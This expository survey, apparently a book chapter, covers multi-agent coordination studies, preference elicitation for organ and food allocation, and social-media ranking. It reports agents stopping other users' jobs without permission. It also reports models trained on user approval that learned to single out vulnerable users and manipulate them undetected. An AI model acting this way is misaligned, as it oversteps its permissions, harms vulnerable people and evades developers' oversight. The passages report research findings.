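If everyone has a software agent, the agents have to deal with one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares a single coordinator that serves every user with a team in which each user has a separate agent. It tests up to five recent language models in 77 scenarios across four settings. In the first, researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. In the second, software developers share the machines that test their code before a release. In the third, urgent patients need same-day appointments at a fully booked clinic, and the agent must also rebook any patient it displaces. In the fourth, a group orders food or books a trip together, and one member has a special request.

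The table shows results for Claude Opus 5, one of the models tested, when the agents in a team could message each other.

| Setting | Measure | One coordinator | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% |
| Software release | Share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% | 70.5% |

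In the group bookings, coordinators met the special request about twice as often as teams did. When the Opus 5 team could not send messages, its score on the computing budget fell to 7 per cent. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5 teams did better without messages.

The teams failed in different ways. On the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. When a patient in the clinic missed her deadline, at least one Opus 5 agent usually had all the facts about her, but the agents often booked her for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment. In group bookings, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but in a third to a half of cases the message had not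 reached it by the time it paid.

Some GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually produced more total value than runs of the same scenario without it. Training agents on total value alone could therefore teach them to override other people's decisions.

Paliskara and colleagues fixed many of these failures, using a different remedy in each setting. When they added a leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight shared the budget better than the coordinator did. In the clinic, firmer instructions about booking urgent patients raised the Opus 5 team's success rate to 95.3 per cent. For group bookings, the researchers blocked payment until the agent had read its messages. In reruns of failed cases, Opus 5 teams met the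 request 73 per cent of the time with this check and 46 per cent without it. But agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have no leader or common instructions.

A user whose jobs are the least valuable may get nothing from the coordinator and might do better with her own agent. The simulated users had no chance to learn from experience, but real researchers who noticed that the coordinator favoured urgent jobs would have a reason to call all their jobs urgent.

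### Models trained on simulated users' approval

Researchers can also use simulated people to look for harm that they could not ethically cause to real ones. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models to win approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up ratings. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users for better ratings. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

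Training can lead to this because it rewards even tiny increases in the average rating. Suppose 2 per cent of users are vulnerable, and manipulation raises their ratings by one point but lowers everyone else's by one point. Manipulating everybody would lower the average rating by 0.96 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.02.

Such behaviour is also hard to detect. The average rating barely changes, and a developer who reads 50 conversations chosen at random has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no vulnerable users. If those users are happy with the conversations, they won't complain either.

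Simulation is more convincing here than it is for tax policy, because one clear example is enough to show that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, whereas recommending a tax rate requires knowing how people would actually respond. Williams and Carroll's experiments provide such an example, and it matches the incentive in the formal account of preferences that a system can influence. The experiments can't show how common such manipulation would be among real users, because the researchers decided how many simulated users were vulnerable and what would work on them.

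## Studies that ask stakeholders how to allocate organs and food

A transplant service can't let patients try two allocation rules and then vote for the one they liked better, as players did in the investment game. Some researchers instead ask people to choose between two hypothetical cases at a time, and use the answers to model each person's preferences. They can then count the models' predictions as votes on thousands of real decisions, including ones that nobody foresaw.

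The obvious people to ask about an allocation are its *stakeholders*, the people who are affected by it or help run it. Of the four main projects described here, only the one on food donations asked stakeholders systematically. The others relied on website visitors, crowdworkers and members of academic communities.

### Models that vote for people

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, developed the method for self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Their data came from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors two possible accidents and asks which one the car should choose. Each session has 13 of these dilemmas. By then, about 1.3 million people had made 18.3 million comparisons.

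The researchers described each accident by 23 features, such as how many children, doctors or dogs would die and whether they were crossing legally. The program gives each person a weight for every feature, and it scores an accident by multiplying the features by the weights and adding up the results. If β stands for a person's weights, and x and z for the features of two accidents, she chooses x with probability

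Φ(β · (x − z)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A difference in score of 0 gives a probability of 50 per cent, a difference of 1 gives 84 per cent and a difference of 2 gives 98 per cent. This works much like the usual formula for pairwise comparisons, with a slightly different curve.

A car about to crash has no time to run 1.3 million models, so Noothigattu and colleagues average everybody's weights in advance, and the car picks the option with the best average score. They prove that a wide class of voting rules, including the Borda count and Copeland's rule, would accept the same winner. The proof applies to a hypothetical population whose rankings follow the averaged model. Because that model gives each option a single score, the population's majority preferences can't form cycles, as those of real voters can. The averaging also removes the disagreements that could lead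 these rules to different winners.

Averaging weights also differs from giving each person one vote. Suppose two accidents differ by one unit of a single feature, which Mira weights at 2 and Noor at −1. One vote each would produce a tie, but the average weight is 0.5, so Mira's choice wins. As with the usual formula, the model doesn't distinguish between caring more and answering more consistently.

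In 3,000 test cases with two options each, the averaged model picked the same winner as a Borda count of the individual models 98.2 per cent of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1 per cent. Averaging therefore rarely changes the winner, but the individual models may still describe people incorrectly. Visitors made only 14 comparisons on average, too few to estimate 23 weights precisely. In a simulation with ten features, where the researchers knew each voter's true weights, the learned models picked the right group winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 comparisons per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100.

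Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the error to cancel out across so many people. That should happen with random errors, but not with mistakes that many people share. The researchers acknowledge that visitors to the website may know little about the dilemmas or not think about them for long. They also question the website's choice of features, which include gender and profession, which many people would want a car to ignore, but not how likely each victim is to die.

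Someone also has to decide who counts as a voter. The experiments in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) reuse the Moral Machine data and treat 137 countries as the voters, each with weights fitted to all its residents' answers. The researchers left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete dilemmas and those whose model predicted no better than chance. Iceland would count as much as India if both qualified, whereas under the original scheme a country's influence depends on how many of its residents happened to visit the website.

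### Matching food donations to charities

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) applied the method to 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and canteens. Volunteers drive the food to food pantries, shelters and other organisations. The charity's dispatchers chose the recipients by hand, sometimes for more than 100 donations a day. They often chose for convenience, and a fifth of the recipients received 70 per cent of the donations. The charity wanted to spread the food more fairly without sending volunteers on much longer drives.

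Over a year, the researchers built 23 models with the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two imaginary recipients should get a donation. The recipients differed in up to eight ways, including travel time, the poverty rate of the area they served and how long ago they had last received food. In a later session, participants wrote their own scoring rules, for example by giving up to 30 points for poverty. They then compared their rule with the model trained on their answers, without knowing at first which was which, and chose the one that represented them better. Of the 15 who reached this step, ten chose the trained model and five chose their own rule.

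When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. All but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role, so the researchers averaged the vote shares that participants proposed for each group and divided each group's share evenly among its models.

| Group | Models | Votes out of 100 | Votes per model |
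|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

With one vote per model, staff would have had 13 per cent of the votes. Participants gave them more because staff run the service and see all of it. That is a reasonable argument, but it meant that nearly half of the votes went to the people whose habits had produced the uneven distribution. In their models, staff put most weight on travel time and the date of the last donation, while the other groups spread their weight more evenly.

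To test the result, Lee and colleagues replayed 1,760 donations from 2018 and compared the algorithm's first choices with what the dispatchers had done.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of donations (on a scale of 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per recipient | 2 | 4 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in the area served | 18.3% | 21.6% |
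| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread donations more evenly, sent more of them to poorer areas and shortened the typical trip. The replay respected opening hours and the types of food each recipient accepts. It couldn't show whether volunteers would have signed up for the new routes or recipients would have accepted the extra food.

It is also hard to tell from the comparison how much the votes contributed. Choosing recipients at random produced an even lower Gini index, 32. Lee and colleagues attribute the dispatchers' uneven choices partly to a tendency to think of recipients they have used recently, which any program that considers the whole list would correct. A model built by the three staff members alone, or a simple formula that weighed distance against poverty, might have done nearly as well, but Lee and colleagues report no such comparison.

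The effects on the participants are easier to attribute to the process. Staff discovered that they disagreed with one another about whether to favour larger organisations. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, and began to doubt it when she saw their models. Every participant said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But they were speaking to the researchers who had built it with them, and one donor said he thought it was fair because he had come to trust those researchers. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less after she saw how little weight its staff gave to poverty and access to food.

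The algorithm shows the dispatcher its top 12 recipients, with each one's Borda score and average rank within each group, and the dispatcher makes the final decision. Nearly all the participants liked this arrangement, because a dispatcher knows things that are not in the data, such as which recipient loves peaches and will bake them into pies.

### Breaking ties between kidney patients

For kidneys, the stakes are higher and there is less room for choice. Many patients have a friend or relative who would give them a kidney but whose blood or tissue doesn't match. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. If Ana's donor matches Ben and Ben's donor matches Ana, both can have a transplant. A computer searches the pool for the set of swaps that helps the most patients, and several sets often tie. Suppose Ana could swap with either Ben or Carl, but not both. Two patients get kidneys either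 way, so the exchange needs some way to choose between Ben and Carl.

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked the public to help break such ties. They first asked 100 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk which facts about a patient a kidney policy should consider and which it should ignore. Workers most often said to consider age (80 mentions, against 10 for ignoring it), though the researchers had used age as their example. Next came health problems that people regard as within a patient's control, such as those linked to drinking (53 to 5), and then other health problems (44 to 9). Only 18 workers mentioned whether the patient had dependents.

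The researchers then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had taken one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and was either otherwise healthy or in remission from skin cancer. Another 289 workers judged all 28 possible pairs, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to turn the answers into a score for each patient. In this model, the probability that a worker picks one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of both scores.

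| Patient | Score |
|---|---|
| 30, rarely drinks, healthy | 1.000 |
| 30, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.236 |
| 30, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.103 |
| 70, rarely drinks, healthy | 0.070 |
| 30, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.036 |
| 70, rarely drinks, cancer in remission | 0.024 |
| 70, drinks heavily, healthy | 0.011 |
| 70, drinks heavily, cancer in remission | 0.003 |

Freedman and colleagues also fitted a simpler model in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed amount. The published table appears to swap neighbouring rows of these scores, because the scores fit fixed multipliers only when the rows are swapped back. With the table corrected, the simpler model gives the same order. It divides a patient's score by about 11 for being 70, about 8 for heavy drinking and about 3 for cancer in remission.

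These scores predict choices and shouldn't be read as the value of a life. Noothigattu and colleagues criticise the method on these grounds. If people prefer a younger patient to an older one nine times out of ten, it doesn't follow that society gains nine times as much from saving the younger one. The seven lower scores add up to 0.48, which is less than the score of a healthy 30-year-old who rarely drinks. A program that maximised the total score would therefore save one such patient rather than seven patients, one of each other type, although no worker was asked about such a trade.

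Freedman and colleagues avoid the problem by using the scores only to break ties. Their program first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then picks the set of matches with the highest total score among those that match that many. When scores only break ties, mainly the order of the patients matters. The researchers tested replacement scores that kept the order but fell in tiny equal steps from 1 to 0.993, and the results hardly changed.

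Breaking ties still makes a big difference to individual patients. In simulations of five years of daily matching, about 62 per cent of pairs found a match with or without the scores. With them, pairs whose patient was in the top category found a match nearly twice as often as those in the bottom category. Nearly all the effect was on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. The other pairs have enough possible swaps that priority hardly matters.

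The researchers don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. A real policy would need to cover more than two ages, and the people who set it would need expert advice, for instance on the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Asking about outcomes in heart transplantation

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) ask people what the whole transplant system should achieve, and a computer works out which patients to choose. They argue that asking people to choose between patients confuses the means with the ends. Someone who always gives the heart to the sicker patient might be dismayed to learn that, over thousands of transplants, this rule results in many recipients living only a short time afterwards.

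Each question compares two imaginary versions of the US heart transplant system on six outcomes. In one example, option B gives 0.7 more years of life per donor heart than option A and leads to 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list, but it gives 55 fewer transplants a year to patients from deprived communities. The respondent chooses A, B or "too close to call".

The researchers assume that a person's score for a system is a weighted sum of the six outcomes, with weights that add up to 1. They prove that without some assumption about how people combine outcomes, the number of questions needed could grow exponentially with the number of outcomes. But a weighted sum can't express every reasonable view. For example, no fixed weights can describe someone who wants to maximise years of life as long as patients from deprived communities have at least a 60 per cent chance of a transplant,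 and who doesn't care about increases in that chance above 60 per cent.

The program chooses each question based on earlier answers. Suppose only life years and survival on the waiting list matter, that both run from 0 to 1, and that w is the weight on life years. Option A scores 0.6 on life years and 0.8 on survival, and option B scores 0.8 on life years and 0.6 on survival. Someone who chooses B must have a w above 0.5. The program can then ask her to choose between A and a third option with 0.7 on life years and 0.5 on survival, which she should prefer only if w is above 0.75. Each answer halves the range of possible values for w, so five answers narrow it to a width of about 0.03.

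With six outcomes, the possible weights fill a five-dimensional region, and each answer rules out part of it. The program chooses questions that split the remaining region near its middle, so either answer rules out a lot. This works quickly at first but can stall before the region is small enough, so the program switches to another method after at most 30 questions.

The second method finds a person's weights by finding her favourite option. If the squares of every option's six scores add up to 1, her favourite is the one whose scores are in the same proportions as her weights. The program starts from a list of millions of options and discards those that her earlier answers rule out. It then has her rank a small random sample through further comparisons, and discards every option that could not beat her current favourite under any weights consistent with her answers. It repeats this until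 few enough options remain to compare directly.

If people answer without error, this procedure is certain to end with weights close to the true ones, and the researchers can bound the average number of questions it needs. Real people make mistakes, so the researchers also tested the program on simulated people who sometimes misjudged close comparisons. Its estimates had 30 per cent less error than those of a rival method that needs about as many questions.

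Zilberstein and colleagues shared the survey with members of academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering about 40 questions on average and at most 74. Another 22 gave up, typically after a few questions, and the researchers excluded them. Those who finished may be unusually patient or comfortable with tables of percentages.

Each of the 26 then answered ten more randomly chosen questions, which the program had not used to estimate their weights. The estimated weights predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers, or 80 per cent excluding those where people said "too close to call". The paper also reports an accuracy of 91.2 per cent, which counts a wrong prediction as right if the two options' scores were within 0.1 of each other. That margin is generous, since all the policies the researchers later compared scored within 0.16 of one another.

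Thirteen respondents had explained some of their choices in writing, so the weighted sum could be compared with language models that read those explanations. The best language model predicted 79.2 per cent of these respondents' answers, and the weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent. The difference is four answers out of 130, so the weighted sum did about as well as the best language model, at much lower cost.

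The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the result to compute the best allocation of hearts in hindsight, based on records from January to March 2019. They then trained a neural network to imitate that allocation without knowing which patients and donors would arrive next. Finally, they replayed April to December 2019 under the network's policy, the current US policy and a policy that always picks the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

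| Outcome | Average weight | Current policy | Life years only | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per donor heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival of patients without a transplant | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
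| Transplant rate for deprived communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score as a share of the best achievable with hindsight | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The trained policy reaches 95 per cent of the best achievable score, compared with 66 per cent for the current one. Most of this gain did not depend on asking stakeholders, because maximising life years alone reaches 92 per cent. The respondents' other priorities account for the rest, and mainly benefit patients from deprived communities and those who are hard to match.

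Life years gained also have to be estimated, because nobody can observe how long a recipient would have lived without the heart. The policies use such estimates in choosing patients, and the simulation uses estimates to judge the results, so errors in them could make any policy that relies on them look better than it is. The researchers also fitted their statistical models to records from 1987 to 2022, which include the test period.

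The percentages measure success by the average weights of the same 26 people, so they show that the network is good at pursuing a given goal, but not that patients, surgeons or the public share that goal. Even a random sample of 26 people would leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.30 to 0.44 for the weight on life years, and from about 0.20 to 0.36 for the weight on waiting-list survival. No one voted on the finished policy, whereas new players in the Democratic AI experiments voted on the learned rule. The researchers could have shown a new group of people the results of the three policies on the same survey screen and asked which they preferred.

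Questions about outcomes also have a weakness, because people may care about how a system treats patients as well as about its totals. The workers in the kidney study thought it mattered whether a patient had been a heavy drinker. None of the six outcomes reflects that view, or the view that someone who has waited two years should not lose a heart to a newcomer. The researchers, not the respondents, decided to leave out judgements about drinking when they chose the six outcomes, though some readers will be glad that the method ignores them.

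### Whether people would answer the same way again

Neither organ study can show that people's preferences are stable enough for a model to vote on their behalf for many years. Workers in the kidney study judged each pair once, in a survey that took seven minutes on average, and respondents in the heart study answered their ten extra questions straight after the others.

Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person would choose A nine times out of ten on a hard question, depending on her mood. If she answers it on two different days, she will contradict herself 18 per cent of the time. Even a perfect model, which always predicts A, will be wrong 10 per cent of the time. The heart study's 75.8 per cent could therefore reflect a poor model, inconsistent people or both. Repeating some of the questions a week later would have helped to separate the two.

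The food study comes closest to such a test, because its participants came back several times. After writing their own rules, thirteen of them answered another 50 to 100 questions so that their models would reflect their current views. One volunteer had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. When she had to write a rule, she decided that size shouldn't matter, then checked whether she could stick to that in new cases. This kind of change seems to be an improvement, and a model trained only on her first session would have kept her earlier inconsistency.

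In other cases it is harder to say which answers to trust. When one of the charity's staff compared pairs of recipients, she thought about daily operations and favoured short trips. When she wrote a rule, she favoured poor areas. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons, because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A manager at a recipient organisation chose his own rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his later answers and the model trained on his comparisons predicted 90 per cent. He thought that policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions, so he believed that a model that predicted his answers well was just reproducing his mistakes.

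Across the 14 participants with complete results, the trained models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of answers to new questions, and the written rules 78 per cent. Accuracy varied widely between participants. For one volunteer, the trained model was right only 56 per cent of the time, while her own rule was right 80 per cent of the time. A system that automatically used the trained model would have given her a nearly random vote. Letting participants inspect both models and choose between them was a useful safeguard, though it took a session of 60 to 90 minutes with a researcher.

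### Whom to ask

How much the choice of respondents matters depends on the decision. In the heart study, the trained policy does better than the current one on five of the six outcomes and worse only on distance. If the simulation is right, almost any group would prefer the trained policy, unless its members cared a great deal about how far hearts travel. But compared with the policy that maximises life years, the trained policy gains about a tenth of a year less per heart and helps more disadvantaged patients, so a group of transplant surgeons and a group of patients from deprived communities could well disagree about which is better.

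Based on the kidney scores, workers would choose a healthy 30-year-old who drinks heavily over a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drinks only about 60 per cent of the time. The workers' average age was 37, and none was older than 70. An older group might reverse the order, and because the order determines who gets priority, some hard-to-match patients would gain and others would lose.

Crowdworkers are cheap and quick to recruit. Freedman and colleagues paid a dollar for 28 judgements. Their workers ranged widely in age, education and politics, but were not necessarily a representative sample. The heart study's respondents were less varied. Fourteen of the 26 had doctorates, 16 were 35 or younger, and only one lived in the South of the United States. The published details don't show whether any of them had been a transplant patient or had worked with one.

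A representative sample would correct such imbalances, which matters most where groups differ. The survey of fairness in 60 countries found large differences in how groups view inequality that comes from luck. But representative respondents may know no more about transplantation than crowdworkers do, and a short survey gives them little chance to learn. A panel of randomly selected citizens who hear evidence over several days could ask a doctor about the outlook for skin cancer before deciding how much it should count. Such a panel costs far more per person, so it would be small and might include nobody with a rare condition. A designer could use a panel to decide which outcomes or attributes to consider, then a large representative survey to estimate how much weight each should get.

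People who are directly affected know things that a random sample doesn't, but they are hard to reach, and those who are easiest to reach may not be the most affected. Lee and colleagues recruited recipient organisations, volunteers and donors who replied to a request sent through the charity's mailing list. All but one of the participants were white. The people who eat the food had no vote, because the charity had no contact details for them and Lee and colleagues reasoned that they knew too little about how the service worked to weigh its effects on everyone involved. But a client can say whether the pantry runs out of food before she gets there without knowing how dispatching works. Staff at pantries and shelters spoke for the clients. They may understand their clients well, but they also have an interest in how much food their organisation receives.

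Affected people also have more reason to answer strategically. In Pittsburgh, each recipient organisation had about three votes in 100, so the manager of one large pantry would have gained little by exaggerating how much size should count. But if all the large pantries did so together, they might outvote the small ones.

One can also argue against consulting more people. Participation takes a lot of time. The food study asked each person for at least four hours, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out before the end. Charities, hospitals and public agencies already have people whose job is to make these decisions and who can be held responsible for them. An agency can cite a survey instead of defending a hard choice, and the respondents may be a few dozen volunteers who can't be held responsible for it.

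This is a good argument against letting a survey decide, but a weaker one against showing the results to the people who make the decisions. Existing procedures are not always as accountable as they look. Freedman and colleagues describe the priority weights in most kidney exchanges as "often opaque and set in an ad-hoc fashion by a committee". The Pittsburgh dispatchers had applied different priorities for years without realising it. Once they had models of their own and other people's views, they could see where they disagreed and had to give reasons. One of them said she might use the other groups' rankings to choose between two recipients that seemed equally good.

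## Evidence from deployed feeds, ratings and allocation systems

A social network ranks posts for millions of people, so nobody can overrule each ranking the way a dispatcher in Pittsburgh could overrule the algorithm's. Whatever signal the company chooses takes effect directly. Deployed systems produce far more data than games with coins or flowers, but outside researchers can rarely change the rule and observe the effect. They mostly compare what a system did with what its users say they wanted.

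### Feeds that rank by engagement

Large social networks mostly rank posts by predicted engagement. For each user and post, a program estimates how likely the user is to like, reply to, share or linger over the post. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen and adds the results into a single score. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, note that X, formerly Twitter, weights a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that ratio, a post with a 2 per cent chance of a reply and a 5 per cent chance of a like scores 0.02 × 27 + 0.05 = 0.59, while a post with a 30 per cent chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores only 0.30. A post that annoys a user into arguing can therefore rank above one she would enjoy.

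In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. This chronological feed is a useful baseline because it already reflects users' choices of whom to follow.

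The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers typically vary).

| Outcome | Effect of engagement ranking |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
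| Reader's opinion of her own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such political tweets | −0.18 |

Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred tweets ranked by engagement to a plain list of recent ones, so engagement is some evidence of what people want. It was misleading for political tweets, where users preferred the recent ones. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that judged the feed by time spent would therefore conclude that it served users well, even for political tweets.

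### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed for each user. They gave each of the roughly 20 tweets in her survey a score of 1 if she wanted to see tweets like it, 0 if she was indifferent and −1 if she didn't want to, then kept the ten with the highest scores. Tweets in this stated-preference feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and political hostility than those in the engagement feed.

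As a side effect of the improvement, readers saw fewer tweets from the other side, which accounted for almost all of the drop in partisanship. The feed was less hostile because it left out attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The researchers found no significant difference between the two feeds in how readers felt about either side afterwards.

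One might expect this when each person chooses only for herself. A reader has good reason to remove insults aimed at her, but the people targeted by the insults she keeps have no say in her feed. Asking users what they want can correct for impulsive clicking and still ignore everyone else the posts affect. When tweets tied on stated preference, Milli and colleagues favoured the ones without hostility, which greatly reduced hostile content without giving readers more from their own side. But the researchers chose to add this goal, which the readers' answers alone would not have produced.

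The stated-preference results are exploratory and draw on a narrow set of tweets. Engagement ranking had already selected about half of the 20 tweets, so readers may have had few civil ones from the other side to choose. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The survey measured immediate reactions to each tweet, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect of the ranking on political polarisation over up to three months.

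Epstein and colleagues found a similar gap on X in late 2024 using a different measure. They asked 715 Americans how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others, and used a language model to identify these values in posts. They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the ranking of those values in the person's feed. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation was −0.15 for the values that X's ranking algorithm amplified among those posts.

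Replies may explain part of this misalignment. The posts that people liked or reposted fitted their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats, probably because people often reply to object. A program that treats a reply as a strong sign of interest will then show the user more posts to object to. The misalignment was also worse for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and the Republican figure was slightly positive in a repeat of the study. Epstein and colleagues say they have not tested this explanation causally, and their engagement data come from only 149 people.

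### How Community Notes counts ratings

X also runs Community Notes, which gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if its score is high enough. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced similar systems.

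The score comes from *matrix factorisation*. Imagine a huge table with a row for each rater, a column for each note and a rating in the few cells where somebody has rated something. The program looks for a small set of numbers that reproduces the filled cells as closely as possible. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula for the rating that rater u should give note n:

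predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

A helpful rating counts as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. The average of all ratings is μ, and i_u is how generous this rater usually is. The rater's viewpoint is f_u and the note's is f_n. The program gives similar viewpoints to people who have rated the same notes in similar ways. It isn't told who is on the left or the right, but in practice the resulting scale mostly follows political orientation. The note's score, i_n, measures how helpful people find the note beyond what their generosity and viewpoint would predict. X requires a score of at least 0.40 and a note viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and applies some further checks.

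Suppose half of raters have a viewpoint of −0.5, the other half have a viewpoint of 0.5, and all are of average generosity. Selvam and colleagues put μ and the average i_u at 0.17 each, so the predicted rating is 0.34 before accounting for the note. A helpful rating (1) is then 0.66 above the prediction, and an unhelpful one (0) is 0.34 below. If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note means fitting a straight line to these differences, with viewpoint on the horizontal axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint, and the line's height at viewpoint zero is the note's score.

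| Note | Helpful ratings from one side | Helpful ratings from the other side | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80 of 100 | 0.42 |
| B | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 of 100 | 0.17 |
| C | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 0.32 |

Notes A and B have the same number of helpful ratings, so a simple vote would rank them equally. For note A, the average difference is 0.46 on both sides, so the line is flat. For note B, it is 0.66 on one side and −0.34 on the other, so the line slopes steeply and passes through 0.16 in the middle, no matter how many more raters the first side has.

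The program also penalises large numbers, which pulls scores towards zero when a note has few ratings. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), this affects the score as much as adding about nine ratings exactly at the raters' usual level. When the two sides are equally represented, the score is therefore the sum of the differences divided by the number of ratings plus 8.97. Note A gets 46 / 108.97 = 0.42 and appears on X. Note C has the same share of support but gets only 9.2 / 28.97 = 0.32. With four in five raters still in favour, it would need 60 ratings to pass. Note B gets 0.17 because the penalties barely change its score.

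Selvam and colleagues show that, under this aggregation rule, an unhelpful rating can raise a note's score. Suppose 20 people with a viewpoint of −0.5 have all rated a note helpful, which gives it a score of about 0.24. A rater further out on the same side, at −1, then rates it unhelpful. The line now has to fall towards that end, which raises it in the middle, and the score rises to about 0.28. The higher score reflects a sensible guess that the note appeals to people nearer the centre, but the critic has helped a note that she wanted to stop. Laprevotte points out the opposite problem, that a mildly favourable rating can push a note below the threshold.

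The single scale of viewpoints is another limit, because two groups that disagree about something unrelated to politics can look like a single group, and the formula then doesn't reward agreement between them. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's explanation that more dimensions would risk fitting the program to noise. Selvam and colleagues add that extra dimensions might pick up tastes in humour or writing style, and the system would then reward notes for uniting people who like jokes with people who don't.

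### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The notes that pass seem to be accurate and to reduce the spread of misleading posts. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study that judged 97 per cent of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines entirely accurate. They cite two others in which attaching a note cut reposts by 46 per cent and the spread of misleading posts by 62 per cent. Miller and colleagues run Community Notes at X, but other researchers led these three studies.

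The system's weakness is that it can leave out good notes. Laprevotte reports that X shows only about 9 per cent of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post, when most people who will ever see the post have already seen it. Meta shows 6 per cent. Among posts with at least one proposed note, 91 per cent never get a public one. Many of the hidden notes may be wrong or unnecessary, but accurate notes that one side dislikes also stay hidden. The studies of accuracy looked at notes that had passed, so they can't show how many good ones the rule rejects.

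For many notes the obstacle is a shortage of ratings. Laprevotte examined about 530,000 notes that had met all the main requirements except the score. A third of them, like note C, had a high enough average but needed more ratings of the same quality. Many will never get them. Among those at least six months old, 44 per cent had received no further ratings from established raters after their first day.

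Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence behind it is at least as strong, on eight measures, as the evidence behind several notes X has already published. The measures include the strength of support and opposition on each side. When he replayed 857,256 notes from late 2025 to August 2026, this rule published 75 per cent of the notes that X had published and about 36,000 more. When both rules published a note, his published it a median of 0.9 hours earlier. Raters X had sampled from its contributors liked the additional notes about as much as those that only X's rule published. A replay can't show whether earlier publication would attract new raters or how people would try to exploit the new rule.

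### Coordinated raters

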